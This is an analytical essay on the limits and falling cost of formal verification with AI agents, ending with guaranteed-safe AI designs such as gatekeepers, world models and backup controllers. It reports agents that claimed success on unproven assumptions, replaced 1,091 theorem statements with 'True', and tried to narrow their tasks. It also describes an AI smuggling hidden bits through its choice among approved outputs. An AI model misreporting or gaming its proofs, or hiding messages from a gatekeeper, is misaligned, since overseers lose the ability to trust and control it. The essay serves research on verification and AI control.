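People want to know whether the real machine will do only what they would accept (B ⊆ I). The proof establishes this only if the model includes everything the machine can do (B ⊆ M) and the specification allows nothing that people would reject (S ⊆ I). A proof checker can't settle either condition, because B depends on how physical machines behave and I depends on what people want. Writing I down would produce another specification, and someone would have to decide whether that one was right.

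Writing seL4's two specifications took half a person-year, compared with 11 person-years for the kernel-specific proofs, so specifications were about 4% of the combined effort. If agents had cut the proof effort by a factor of twenty but left the specification effort unchanged, that share would have been nearly half. Even this estimate is probably too low, because the team kept changing the specifications during the proof. Donaldson disputes the old claim in Hall's "Seven Myths of Formal Methods" that the mathematics of specification is easy, and finds specifications harder to write than Hall suggested.

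### Defects that survived a finished proof

The security software that Philipp's agents wrote still contained defects after the verifier had accepted every proof obligation. One was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The program encodes a message by packing the message's bits into a series of numbers. The agent's code always put two bits in each number, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. The code passed the official tests for the smallest size, and only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

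Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. Strictly speaking, the specification omitted the relevant requirement, since the FrodoKEM proof covered only run-time errors. Omissions may be harder to find than false statements, because a reviewer can read every line of a specification without noticing that a requirement is missing.

Another defect was in the agent's implementation of the SSH remote-login protocol. Both ends of an SSH connection compute their encryption keys by hashing four items: a shared secret K, a hash H of the opening exchange, a letter X that labels the key, and a session identifier. The standard puts them in the order K, H, X, identifier, but the agent wrote K, X, H, identifier. The opening handshake with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, still worked because it depends on H and not on the finished keys, but the first encrypted packet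 failed. Testing the agent's program against itself would not have revealed the defect, because both copies would have computed the same wrong keys.

A human reviewer had to catch Philipp's agent when it assumed facts it couldn't prove and reported success. In a proof assistant, software can do much of this checking. For example, Rocq can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which takes 17 minutes for the xv6 proof.

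Such a list doesn't show whether a true theorem is useful. At one point, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a theorem that xv6's file system survives crashes, but it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it showed nothing about whether a user's files would survive. An agent had recorded the problem in a design document, in a long list of low-level details that the researchers hadn't read in full. They found out only when they asked an agent to archive the finished projects and it replied that this one wasn't finished. By the end, the project had 165,505 lines of design notes.

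### Errors in the model of the machine

Ebner's proof about the SafeJIT JavaScript engine relies on a model of how Linux runs a program, and the first version of that model was wrong in two ways.

The first error concerned the instruction cache, where a processor keeps copies of instructions it may soon need. On RISC-V, the cache can still hold old instructions after a program has written new ones to the same place. A just-in-time compiler constantly writes new code, so it has to call Linux to clear the cache. SafeJIT did this but didn't check whether the call succeeded, so it would have carried on after a failure. The proof still succeeded because the model didn't include an instruction cache.

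The model also assumed that Linux would place all of a program's memory below address 2³⁸. On some RISC-V machines, addresses can go up to 2⁵⁶. SafeJIT stores addresses in 48 bits, so it would have dropped the high bits of any address longer than that and accessed the wrong memory.

Ebner asked an agent built on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found both errors within minutes. Once the Linux model was corrected, the existing proofs failed at the places where the code needed to change. The checker was very useful after someone had noticed the problem, but it could not have found the problem on its own. The agent that wrote the proofs had also written the Linux model, and that model contained the same optimistic assumptions as the engine's code.

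Kaashoek and Zeldovich had less control over their processor model, which came from RISC-V International, which maintains the standard. They found a bug in the model. A page table records which parts of memory a program may use, and the processor marks each entry when the program uses it. In the official model, one core could write this mark without checking whether another core had just deleted the entry. The write would then restore the deleted entry and the program's access to memory that the kernel had reclaimed. The model's developers agreed that this was an error.

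The researchers discovered the error because they couldn't finish a proof. The model allowed something that correct hardware wouldn't do, so M was too large and M ⊆ S failed. SafeJIT's errors made M too small, which makes a proof easier and gives nobody a reason to investigate. A cautious modeller should therefore include behaviour that might not occur. Ebner's corrected model does this by letting every system call fail except the two that end the program.

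Translation tools can introduce errors too. The tool that converts the official RISC-V model into Lean left out a pair of parentheses and made every floating-point register eight bits wide. Donaldson describes a random-testing tool called Equifuzz that found bugs in major commercial equivalence checkers, which chipmakers rely on to approve designs. Some of these bugs could make a checker "prove" something false. Donaldson is not fully convinced, though, that bugs in verification tools do much harm in practice.

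### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

These examples come from people who reported problems in their own projects. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested other people's systems. They found 16 bugs across IronFleet and two systems verified in Coq, Verdi and Chapar.

| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
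|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Many of its bugs were ordinary programming mistakes. Verdi relied on a single network read returning a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. Chapar relied on the network never duplicating messages, so an old update that arrived a second time could overwrite a newer one.

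IronFleet's specification was just 85 lines long, but it didn't require each request to take effect only once, so a short specification can still be incomplete. Two of the bugs in IronFleet's tools could cause the tools to accept incorrect programs.

The study lasted more than eight months and included a search for errors in the protocols themselves, where mature unverified systems have many bugs. It found none, which is good evidence that the proofs worked. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result matches random testing of CompCert, which found bugs only in the compiler's unverified parts and its processor model.

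The specifications, shims and helper scripts that contained the bugs amounted to only a few hundred lines of code per system. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit for this code that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Checking the parts that a proof takes on trust can therefore take far less work than checking the whole system, provided that someone knows which parts they are.

### What a reviewer has to read

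Kaashoek and Zeldovich measured the boundary of their proof by having Rocq list every definition that the statement of the final theorem depends on. There were 630, not counting the official processor model and the contents of the kernel and disk files.

| What the theorem's statement depends on | Lines |
|---|---|
| What may appear on the console | 1,591 |
| Models of the devices | 1,797 |
| Model of the machine and its shared memory | 1,202 |
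| Initial disk image | 37 |
| Total | 4,627 |
| Official RISC-V model, in addition | 21,212 |

The 4,627 lines are 0.3% of the project's 1.6 million. If a careful reviewer can read 100 lines an hour, these definitions would take about 46 hours, the official model another 212, and the whole development about nine years of full-time work.

The comparison with the kernel is less favorable, because the reviewer has to read 70% as many lines of definitions as there are lines of kernel, or nearly four times as many with the official model. The definitions are easier to review in one respect, since the reader only has to decide whether a given console output should be allowed, rather than imagine every order in which several cores might act.

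Much of the reading also needs to be done only once. The same processor model applies to every program that runs on that processor, and SafeJIT reused the xv6 project's configuration of the model. Such sharing is still uncommon. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* describes the dozens of incompatible formal models of the C language, memory and concurrency as a problem. Agreeing on one model would let projects share the work of reviewing it, though an error in it would then affect every proof that relies on it.

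The choice of theorem also affects how much there is to read. A more general theorem about xv6 depends on 6,660 lines of definitions, 1,788 of which come from the proof method itself. The console theorem does not depend on those 1,788 lines because it refers only to things a user could see.

The reviewer must also check that the theorem's assumptions can all be true at once. If no real starting state satisfied them, the theorem would hold trivially and guarantee nothing. Ebner showed that suitable starting values exist for the processor's registers, but did not show that a suitable complete starting state exists for the program.

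### Testing what nobody can prove

Conformance tests check the condition B ⊆ M on a sample of cases. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short programs on their emulator, circuit board and simulated chip, and saved a page of memory after each run. They had to prove that the model could produce the same page. When several cores raced to use the same memory, the proof had to give an order of events that led to the observed result.

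The 77 tests exposed 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, such as differences in the registers' initial values. Others required new proofs. The model's disk carried out requests in the order they arrived, but the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them, so the team had to change the model and the proof of the disk driver. The emulator also produced memory behaviour that the original model ruled out, because one core could briefly read an old value after another core had written a new one.

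At least one gap remains. Processors keep a small cache of page-table entries, and the official model fixes its size and layout. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover processors that organise this cache differently, and the researchers left that problem for others.

Specifications can be tested in a similar way, by trying to make them accept a wrong program. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) did this for 500 real bug reports from Python projects. One report concerned a histogram whose axes cut off part of the plot. The specification requires the program to draw a box that contains every point and has at least one point touching each of its four sides. Without the second requirement, a program that drew an enormous box would pass.

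AI agents wrote these specifications, which then had to survive several checks:

- The original, faulty program must fail verification.
- When a tool changes one operator in the correct program, such as "less than" to "greater than", most of the altered versions must fail too.
- Other agents try to write an incorrect program that meets the specification.
- They also look for an input on which the correct program violates it.

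### How much of this work AI can take over

There is good evidence that agents can find faults in specifications that people have missed. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had agents work through CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with specifications written by people. The agents found faults in 80 of them, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. An earlier method based on automatic testing had flagged only 18 entries. If people left faults in half the specifications in a published benchmark, AI reviewers do not need to be very reliable to do better.

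The agents also wrote their own specifications. Over several attempts, the best agent produced a defensible specification for 98.8% of the problems, although this figure depends partly on the agents' own judgement.

AI can also search for counterexamples in much larger programs. *FM-Agent* (2026) describes a system in which language models write specifications for a program's functions and then reason about whether the code meets them. The system found 522 new bugs, including 339 in a single compiler. Because a language model does the reasoning, finding no bugs would not prove the code correct, but this is a low-effort way to find where the code departs from its apparent purpose.

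The results are much weaker when the agent has no correct answer to work from. Ma and colleagues' agents could see the accepted fix and its tests while building the 500 specifications. The team then gave Claude Opus 4.8 only the bug reports and asked it to write a specification, fix the bug and verify the result. 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Those that failed usually described only part of the required behaviour.

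Verifying against its own specification didn't help the model fix more bugs. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, its success rate rose from 85% to 95%. The proof tools were the same, so the improvement came from the correct specification.

Better models will probably write better specifications, but some of the difficulty comes from ambiguous requests. In 13 of the CLEVER problems, the English description had more than one reasonable meaning. For problems where Claude hadn't yet matched its specification to the benchmark's, Sosso and colleagues asked it to write every reasonable version. It produced 290 candidates for 105 problems, and only 15 were equivalent to the official specification. Many of the official specifications were faulty, which explains some of the mismatches. But among the 80 problems with sound specifications, the extra candidates raised the number matched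 only from 61 to 65.

Ma and colleagues say that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an informal intention. An agent can reduce the work of checking, for example by finding an input for which two readings give different results and asking a person which result is right. This is much quicker for the person than reading pages of logic, but it works only if the agent thinks of the question and the person knows the answer.

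The amount of human work that remains therefore depends on what already exists to check a specification against. A published standard gives the order of the four SSH fields, so an agent could have checked it there or tested the program against OpenSSH without human help. A new product has no such reference, so its designers have to decide what they want. For an AI system that must avoid harming people, they would have to decide far more than they would for the SSH fields.

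## Verification overhead over time: the estimate

Most of the labour figures below combine specification with proof, because few projects report their specification work separately. The only case not already discussed comes from *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026), in which an AI agent wrote the same three compiler optimisations with and without a correctness proof. A dash marks a missing figure, and "with code" means the labour includes writing the program.

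| Year | System | Lines of code | Property proved | Person-years per kLOC | Cost relative to unverified work | Cost of a change | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | seL4 kernel | 8,700 | Functional correctness | 2.4 (2.6 with code) | 3.8–10.3 times | 2 days to 2 person-years | Messages 10–21% slower |
| 2009 | CompCert compiler | About 6,000 | Compiled program behaves as its source does | 0.5 with code | – | 1–3 months per new pass | 12% slower than GCC's second level |
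| 2009 | Core i7 execution cluster | About 300,000 | Correct results for microinstructions | 0.07 | About 1, because proof replaced tests | – | – |
| 2015 | IronFleet | 5,114 | Functional correctness and progress | 0.7 with code | – | – | A rival handled up to 2.4 times as many requests |
| 2016 | BilbyFs, two operations | 500 | Functional correctness | 0.6 | – | – | About twice the processor time |
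| 2017 | Brazilian flight software | About 170,000 | None (reviews and tests) | 0.9 with code | – | – | – |
| 2026 | xv6 kernel | 6,657 | Kernel invariants and the output of some commands | 0.08 at most | – | 35 minutes of agent time (median) | – |
| 2026 | SafeJIT engine | About 6,500 | No crashes | 0.01 with code | At least 40 times (first version) | – | 0.5–2.9 times Node.js's running time |
| 2026 | Three compiler optimisations | About 2,400 | Program's meaning preserved | – | 3.7–9.3 times | – | Mixed |

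Only seL4 has a figure in every column. Five of the nine rows have no figure for relative cost, because hardly anyone builds the same system both with and without a proof. The properties range from "never crashes" to full functional correctness, so the labour column can't be read as a trend. The flight software has no proof, yet it took more labour per line than CompCert or IronFleet.

### The fall in absolute effort

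seL4 and xv6 make the closest pair. Both are kernels written mostly in C, they are similar in size, and both teams had to build a framework before they could prove much. The arithmetic is:

- seL4: 20.5 person-years ÷ 8.7 kLOC = 2.4 person-years per kLOC
- xv6: 2 people × 102/365 of a year ÷ 6.657 kLOC = 0.084 person-years per kLOC

On these figures, labour per line fell 28-fold in 17 years. Other reasonable ways of counting give smaller falls.

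| Way of counting | Fall |
|---|---|
| All of seL4's correctness work, per line | 28-fold |
| Only seL4's 11 person-years of kernel-specific proof | 15-fold |
| All correctness work, if effort grows with the square of code size | 21-fold |
| Kernel-specific proof, with the same correction for size | 12-fold |
| Money per line, at $200,000 a person-year and metered token prices | 15-fold |

None of these rows allows for xv6 being a simpler kernel with a different theorem. If xv6 was three times easier to verify, which is a guess, the lowest figure drops from 12 to 4. The figures could also be too low, because the two researchers probably didn't work on xv6 full-time for 102 days. If they spent half their time on it, the highest figure rises from 28 to 56.

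A fair range for the fall is therefore 4- to 55-fold, with a middle estimate of about 15-fold. Based on seL4's figures, experts with agents might now verify a similar kernel in between four months and three years of one person's time, instead of 11 to 20 person-years. A less expert team would probably need longer. Ringer and colleagues observed in 2020 that most of the large successes came from small groups of highly trained researchers, often close to the people who built the proof assistant. Expertise therefore lowers both the old and new figures, so it affects how much effort a newcomer would need more than it affects the size of the fall.

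Comparisons within a single project give similar answers. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) reports directing an agent that proved one pass of CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Rocq's own language. The proof has about 7,800 lines and took roughly 96 hours. Human experts had spent several months on a 5,300-line proof of a closely related pass, which the agent could use as a template. If "several months" means three to six months at 150 working hours each, the experts needed 5 to 9 times as long as the agent. If the 96 hours are four calendar days, they needed about 20 to 45 times as long. Philipp's estimates for FrodoKEM, from 7-fold to 40-fold, also fall inside the range.

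The largest ratio comes from *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which one expert directing agents ported CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The original has 149,038 lines, so the expert ported about 90 times as many lines per person-year as CompCert's first developers wrote. But the agents only had to translate the intermediate languages, theorems and arguments that those developers had invented. Even so, the first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that agents had replaced with "True", which is trivial to prove.

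Verification effort per line showed little sign of a steady fall before agents arrived. CompCert took 0.5 person-years per thousand lines in 2009, and IronFleet took 0.7 in 2015. In *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, Heiser put BilbyFs at 0.6 and seL4 at 1.4, and expected Cogent's automatic translation to C to save only a third to a half of the effort. Even if effort per line had halved between 2009 and 2024, it would have fallen by less than 5% a year.

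### What the published figures leave out

People rarely publish the cost of a proof they gave up on. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* lists several projects that left proofs unfinished. In the 1970s, the UCLA kernel team spent five person-years and finished 90% of its specification but only 20% of its code proofs. PSOS, another kernel project of that decade, never completed any substantial proof about its code. In the 2000s, the German project Verisoft XT set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one machine. The project eventually abandoned that proof and demonstrated some of its techniques on a small, idealised version.

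Suppose a finished proof costs S, a failed attempt costs F, and a fraction f of attempts succeed. Each success then really costs

S + F(1 − f)/f.

If half of all attempts fail and each failure costs as much as a success, the true cost is 2S, twice the published figure. Nobody knows the failure rate f for either period. Agents make attempts cheaper to start and abandon, so there may be more unpublished failures now than in 2009. The xv6 total includes the agents' false starts but not kernels that other people abandoned.

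The estimate also depends on what authors count. Heiser and colleagues put seL4 at about 12 person-years for 8,500 lines, or 1.4 person-years per thousand lines. Including the tools and the kernel itself raises the figure to 2.6, and adding the security, binary and configuration work raises it to 3.6. All three figures are defensible, though the largest is about two and a half times the smallest.

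With agents, the choice can matter much more. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a programming language whose compiler uses a language model to turn specifications into verified programs. For the same three programs, OpenAI's Codex took 33 minutes and an estimated $47, while Anthropic's Claude Code took 21 hours and $1,026. But the Codex programs ran 300 to 400 times slower, and $666 of the Claude Code bill was for optimisation. Reporting only that three verified programs cost $47 would be true, but it would mislead anyone who needed them to run fast.

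Finally, people tend to try new methods on easy targets. xv6 is small and well understood, Ebner could redesign SafeJIT to suit the proof, and the CertiCoq and CompCert agents had human proofs to follow. Agents also look for easier targets on their own, as Rinard's did when it repeatedly tried to narrow the optimisations it had to verify. The choice of targets probably exaggerates the recent fall in cost per line, since seL4 was a hard target for its time. It may also have hidden earlier progress. If researchers used each improvement in tools to attempt something harder, the cost could have stayed flat while the tools got better.

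### Relative overhead has not clearly fallen

seL4's kernel-specific proofs took 5 times as much labour as building the kernel, and all the correctness work, including tools, took 9 times as much. The question is whether agents have reduced this ratio along with the labour.

Rinard's experiment is the best evidence because the agent, the supervisor and the task stayed the same. In the unproved versions, each run of the optimiser also produces a certificate, an argument that the optimisation preserved that program's meaning. A small verified checker then accepts or rejects the certificate, much as CompCert checks its register allocation. In the proved versions, a theorem establishes in advance that the optimiser preserves the meaning of every program.

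| Optimisation | Agent time without proof | Agent time with proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unreachable code | 18 minutes | 5 hours 58 minutes | 19.9 |
| Also removing unused assignments | 1 hour 5 minutes | 8 hours 11 minutes | 7.6 |
| Replacing variables with known constants | 1 hour 10 minutes | 9 hours 40 minutes | 8.3 |
| Total | 2 hours 33 minutes | 23 hours 49 minutes | 9.3 |

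The agent also spent 3 hours 55 minutes improving the certificate checker. Counting that time as part of the unproved work lowers the ratio to 3.7. But an ordinary compiler has no certificates, so the proofs probably took more than 9 times as long as plain unverified work. The agent wrote the proved versions second, which should have made them easier. The comparison covers only three small optimisations in a simple compiler. Agent time isn't the same as human labour, but the proofs also needed about five times as many human prompts.

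SafeJIT's ratio of at least 40 is higher still, but neither its first draft nor seL4's unproved kernel was a finished product. The evidence is too thin to show that relative overhead has risen since 2009, but it makes a large fall unlikely, at least for software that people build from scratch. Hickey argues that AI has reversed the relationship between proof and productivity, making proof essential, but these ratios don't support that as a general claim about cost.

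The ratio can stay high because AI also makes unverified code cheaper. If agents cut the cost of proof 15-fold and the cost of programming 30-fold, seL4's ratio of 5 to 9 would double to between 10 and 18. The cost of programming could plausibly fall faster because an agent can stop working on ordinary code when the tests pass, while a proof isn't finished until it covers every case, including ones that nobody would have tested.

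*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) reports that an agent built the Axon compiler, which Rinard used as a starting point, from scratch in 34 days. New features usually came well before their proofs, so the compiler was unverified for most of that time. A developer who released each feature as soon as it worked would usually have been releasing unproved code.

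Agents may do more to reduce the loss of running speed. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 active hours to improve the Lean version of CompCert while keeping its correctness theorem. Programs compiled with the improved version ran in 11.7% less time than those compiled with the original CompCert on 29 small tests, and 6.9% less on ten larger ones. Part of that difference existed before the agent began. The difference on the small tests is about as large as the 12% penalty Leroy measured against GCC, but Leroy used different programs and a GCC from 2005, so this doesn't show that the gap has closed. Results in Axon were mixed. On the largest benchmark, the proved version of constant replacement took nearly ten times as long to run as the unproved version with its checks, but it was faster on small programs.

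### The comparison a buyer should make

The baseline should include the work of testing and repairing the unverified code, because a buyer needs a product that is ready to use. If testing and repairing SafeJIT's unverified engine had taken 18 hours on top of the first 2, the ratio would have been 4 instead of 40. In aviation, a proof that replaces enough required tests can bring the ratio below 1.

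The difference in price between verified and unverified code often matters more than the ratio. At $200,000 a person-year, seL4 cost $440,000 to write and another $4.1 million to prove correct, including the proof tools. If agents wrote a program for $2,000 and proved it correct for another $18,000, the total would also be about ten times the cost of the code. But a company that expects bugs to cost it $50,000 would pay for that proof and not for seL4's. A fall in absolute cost can therefore bring in many new buyers even if the ratio doesn't change.

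The ratio matters more to a seller whose customers don't pay extra for proof. Even then, delay may be the larger problem. Ten days of proving hardly affects a product with yearly releases, but it would rule out daily releases unless most updates needed as little new proof as the median xv6 update.

### Whether a trend line is justified

It is tempting to fit a curve to the falling labour figures and extend it. The usual choice is an experience curve, also called Wright's law after the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright. In 1936 Wright found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. If C(n) is the cost of the nth unit,

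C(n) = C(1) × n^(−w),

and w is about 0.32 for a 20% fall per doubling.

Such curves have a fairly good record. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) fitted several formulas to past data on 62 technologies and checked their forecasts against later costs. Wright's law did best, closely followed by a generalised form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year. The two performed similarly because production of most of the technologies had grown exponentially, which makes their forecasts nearly the same.

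Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be, using data on 53 technologies. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of cost falls at a steady rate with random shocks of typical size K each year. A forecast for τ years ahead, based on m years of data, has a typical error of

K√(τ + τ²/m).

The τ comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m from having misjudged the trend.

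Between the two kernels, labour fell 28-fold in 17 years, which is 18% a year, or a halving every three and a half years. But two points give no estimate of K, so they can't show how far to trust the forecast. Other projects don't help much because labour depends so heavily on the kind of program. seL4 and CompCert, for example, date from the same year and differ fivefold. If differences of that size distort the comparison between the kernels, the real fall could be anywhere from about 6-fold to 140-fold, or from 10% to 25% a year. The cost studies also covered much more uniform technologies, such as solar panels, whose cost per watt means roughly the same thing every year. What counts as a thousand lines of verified code can vary widely between projects.

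Experience in writing proofs doesn't explain the fall well either. At Wright's rate of a 20% reduction per doubling of cumulative output, a 28-fold reduction takes 15 doublings, or about 30,000-fold growth in output. Starting from only the 200,000 lines of the 2009 seL4 development, that would be 6 billion lines of proof. The xv6 proof, one of the largest in the record, has 1.6 million. The fall probably came instead from experience in building AI models.

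The labour figures therefore fit a break better than a smooth curve. Effort changed little for 15 years, then fell several-fold as soon as capable agents became available, including in the CertiCoq comparison, where the compiler and the kind of theorem stayed much the same. The trend after the break is much less certain. If the 18% trend continued, a kernel like xv6 would take about 0.03 person-years per thousand lines in 2031. If the drop in 2025 and 2026 was a single step, it would still take 0.08, and if the drop was the start of a faster trend, it could take far less.

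There are hints of further progress. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed about 59 prompts a day. Wang's team recorded about 25 human interactions a day, and only three in the whole project gave technical direction. Ebner typed about six prompts a day. But these were three different jobs, and a port needs less direction than a new proof. Repeating the xv6 proof with newer models and counting the hours again would give better evidence than any curve fitted to the existing cases.

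The work of writing specifications may limit how much further verification overhead can fall. If people had to write them at the seL4 team's rate of 0.06 person-years per thousand lines, eliminating the proof effort entirely would reduce the xv6 figure of 0.08 by only about a third.

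## What guaranteed-safe AI proposes and what each part requires

Reducing the work needed for proofs helps guaranteed-safe AI only where its guarantees resemble those researchers have already proved about software. No project in the cost record had to produce a mathematical model of the outside world or a definition of harm.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues say the safety specification should express how much risk society accepts, which they would like the public to decide through deliberation. They also require the world model to cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification. Where the modellers are unsure, the model should if possible allow more outcomes than could really happen, so that any proof is conservative.

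They also grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models that scientists wrote | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
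| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Randomly varied tests |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with physical laws | Logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automatic search for failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
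| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | An estimate that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people want, in every context | The same, starting where failure is likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known error after a limited time |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough to read |

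Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. seL4's correctness proof would count as level 9. A high level for one part can't make up for a low level for another, because a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator is only as reliable as the simulator.

In the gatekeeper arrangement, the AI proposes an output, the verifier checks it against the specification and the world model, and only approved outputs take effect. People therefore don't have to understand how the AI works, and they can keep the same gatekeeper when a developer replaces the AI. A monitor also compares what happens with what the world model predicted. If the two differ, a simpler backup controller takes over, because just switching the AI off can be dangerous, as it would be in a self-driving car on a motorway.

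An AI could still send a hidden message by choosing among outputs that the gatekeeper would approve. A choice among N acceptable outputs carries up to log₂N bits, so an AI picking one of 1,024 acceptable electricity schedules could send 10 bits each time. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's co-authors, suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Many useful tasks have more than one good answer, so the co-author also offers a looser rule that caps the number of bits.

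### Limits built into code and chips

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building the limits into software and hardware. Powerful AI would consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Chips would check the proof and would not run code without one. Secure hardware would control dangerous equipment in the same way. A terrorist group trying to release an AI-designed virus would then fail at several points, because without proofs of safety the DNA synthesiser wouldn't make the sequence and the drones wouldn't take off.

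Tegmark and Omohundro expect that such systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. They propose that neural networks discover useful algorithms and AI then rewrites them as ordinary code. They see no reason for the code to perform worse, since they think the strength of neural networks lies in learning rather than running what they have learned. But nobody has turned a frontier language model into ordinary code that performs as well. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that the conversion may need AI at roughly human level, which could be too late.

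AI has improved quickly at writing verified code from a given specification. Tegmark reported success rates of 82% in Dafny and 27% in Lean in *Provably Safe AI*, and Yao's agents have since reached 95.0% in Lean on a different benchmark. The programs were small, and someone had already written down what each one should do, but nobody has such a description of what a language model knows.

Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable advanced AI. They argue that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. This is correct for a complete mathematical description of the system. However, a team that fails to find a proof can't conclude that none exists, because the shortest one may be too long to find. A proof also doesn't rule out attacks on something the description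 leaves out.

### A controller for a power grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes balancing an electricity grid as one of the early applications for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. A much simplified version of this application shows how the parts of guaranteed-safe AI fit together.

Suppose a controller has to keep a power grid's frequency within 0.5 hertz of its normal 50 hertz, and makes one correction a minute. Let x be the deviation from 50 hertz at the start of a minute, u the correction, w the disturbance from changes in supply and demand, and x′ the deviation a minute later.

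- World model: x′ = x − u + w, where w is never larger than 0.08 in either direction
- Safety specification: |x| ≤ 0.5 at the start of every minute

The backup controller removes a fifth of the deviation, so u = x/5. If |x| ≤ 0.5, then |x′| is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.48. By induction, a grid that starts within the limit stays within it.

A neural network now proposes corrections that cost less, perhaps by using batteries more sparingly. The gatekeeper accepts a proposal only if |x − u| + 0.08 ≤ 0.5, and otherwise the backup acts, so nobody has to prove anything about the network. When x is 0.30, the gatekeeper accepts a correction of 0.05, which leaves a deviation of at most 0.33, but rejects a correction of −0.15, which could push the deviation to 0.53.

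The remaining risk is that the world model is wrong. A large power station might fail and cause a disturbance bigger than 0.08. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will really be safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Chance of a model error each minute | Guaranteed chance of a safe day | Guaranteed chance of a safe year |
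|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.86% | 59% |
| 1 in 52 million | 99.997% | 99% |

Shorter guarantees are therefore much easier to justify. The reply to critics favours them for this reason, with a fresh check before each renewal. To support the 1-in-52-million figure from data alone at 95% confidence, the operator would need about three times 52 million minutes of records, or roughly 300 years, without one exception and from an unchanged grid.

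Engineers could instead make the model more conservative by allowing for disturbances of up to 0.1. Exceptions would be rarer, but the gatekeeper would reject more proposals, and the backup would only just stay within the limit, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 is exactly 0.5. If the model allowed for 0.11, the proof would fail and the operator would need a stronger backup, such as more batteries. The operator would be paying for this equipment because too little is known about the grid, and better proof-writing would not reduce the expense.

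### Which past costs apply

The gatekeeper's code is ordinary software, so the record of past verification effort applies to it directly. If it had 10,000 lines, a correctness proof would take about 24 person-years at seL4's 2009 rate and less than one at the rate Kaashoek and Zeldovich achieved on xv6. Each of the AI's proposals also needs a proof. In the grid example the proof is one line of arithmetic, but for a complicated plan the AI would have to find a long proof before it could act.

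The closest precedent for a world model is the official model of RISC-V processors. Even that model contained an error, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich could test it against real hardware. A model of a power grid would be harder to test, because operators can't cause blackouts to check its predictions.

World models often also have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest using a model that allows a range of behaviour and requiring the proof to hold for all of it. Such a model is fairly easy to write, but it may allow so much that no controller can be proved safe. A model that lets every household switch on every appliance in the same second would have this problem.

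The grid's frequency limit was easy to write because engineers already use one. Harm to people is much harder to define. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis proposes a limit p on the probability that the AI injures someone who would otherwise have been unharmed:

P(injured if the AI acts, and not injured if it does nothing) ≤ p.

To use this, a team has to define injury in terms of the model's states, choose p, and model what would have happened if the AI had acted differently. Suppose the controller cuts off one district to prevent a wider blackout, and a patient there who depends on a ventilator at home dies. The AI caused that death only if the patient would have survived the wider blackout. seL4's specification describes what each system call may do, so writing it didn't require answering questions like this.

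Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to reuse a world model and specification for each new AI system, much as one compiler proof covers many programs, so some of the cost would be shared. That should work when a better AI system takes over the same job. But a world model of a power grid won't help a hospital, so each new use would need its own modelling work.

### Proofs about the network itself

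A gatekeeper has to check every action while the system runs. Developers can avoid this by proving in advance that a neural network will never produce an unacceptable output. In the grid example, if N(x) is the network's correction, they would have to prove that |x − N(x)| ≤ 0.42 whenever |x| ≤ 0.5.

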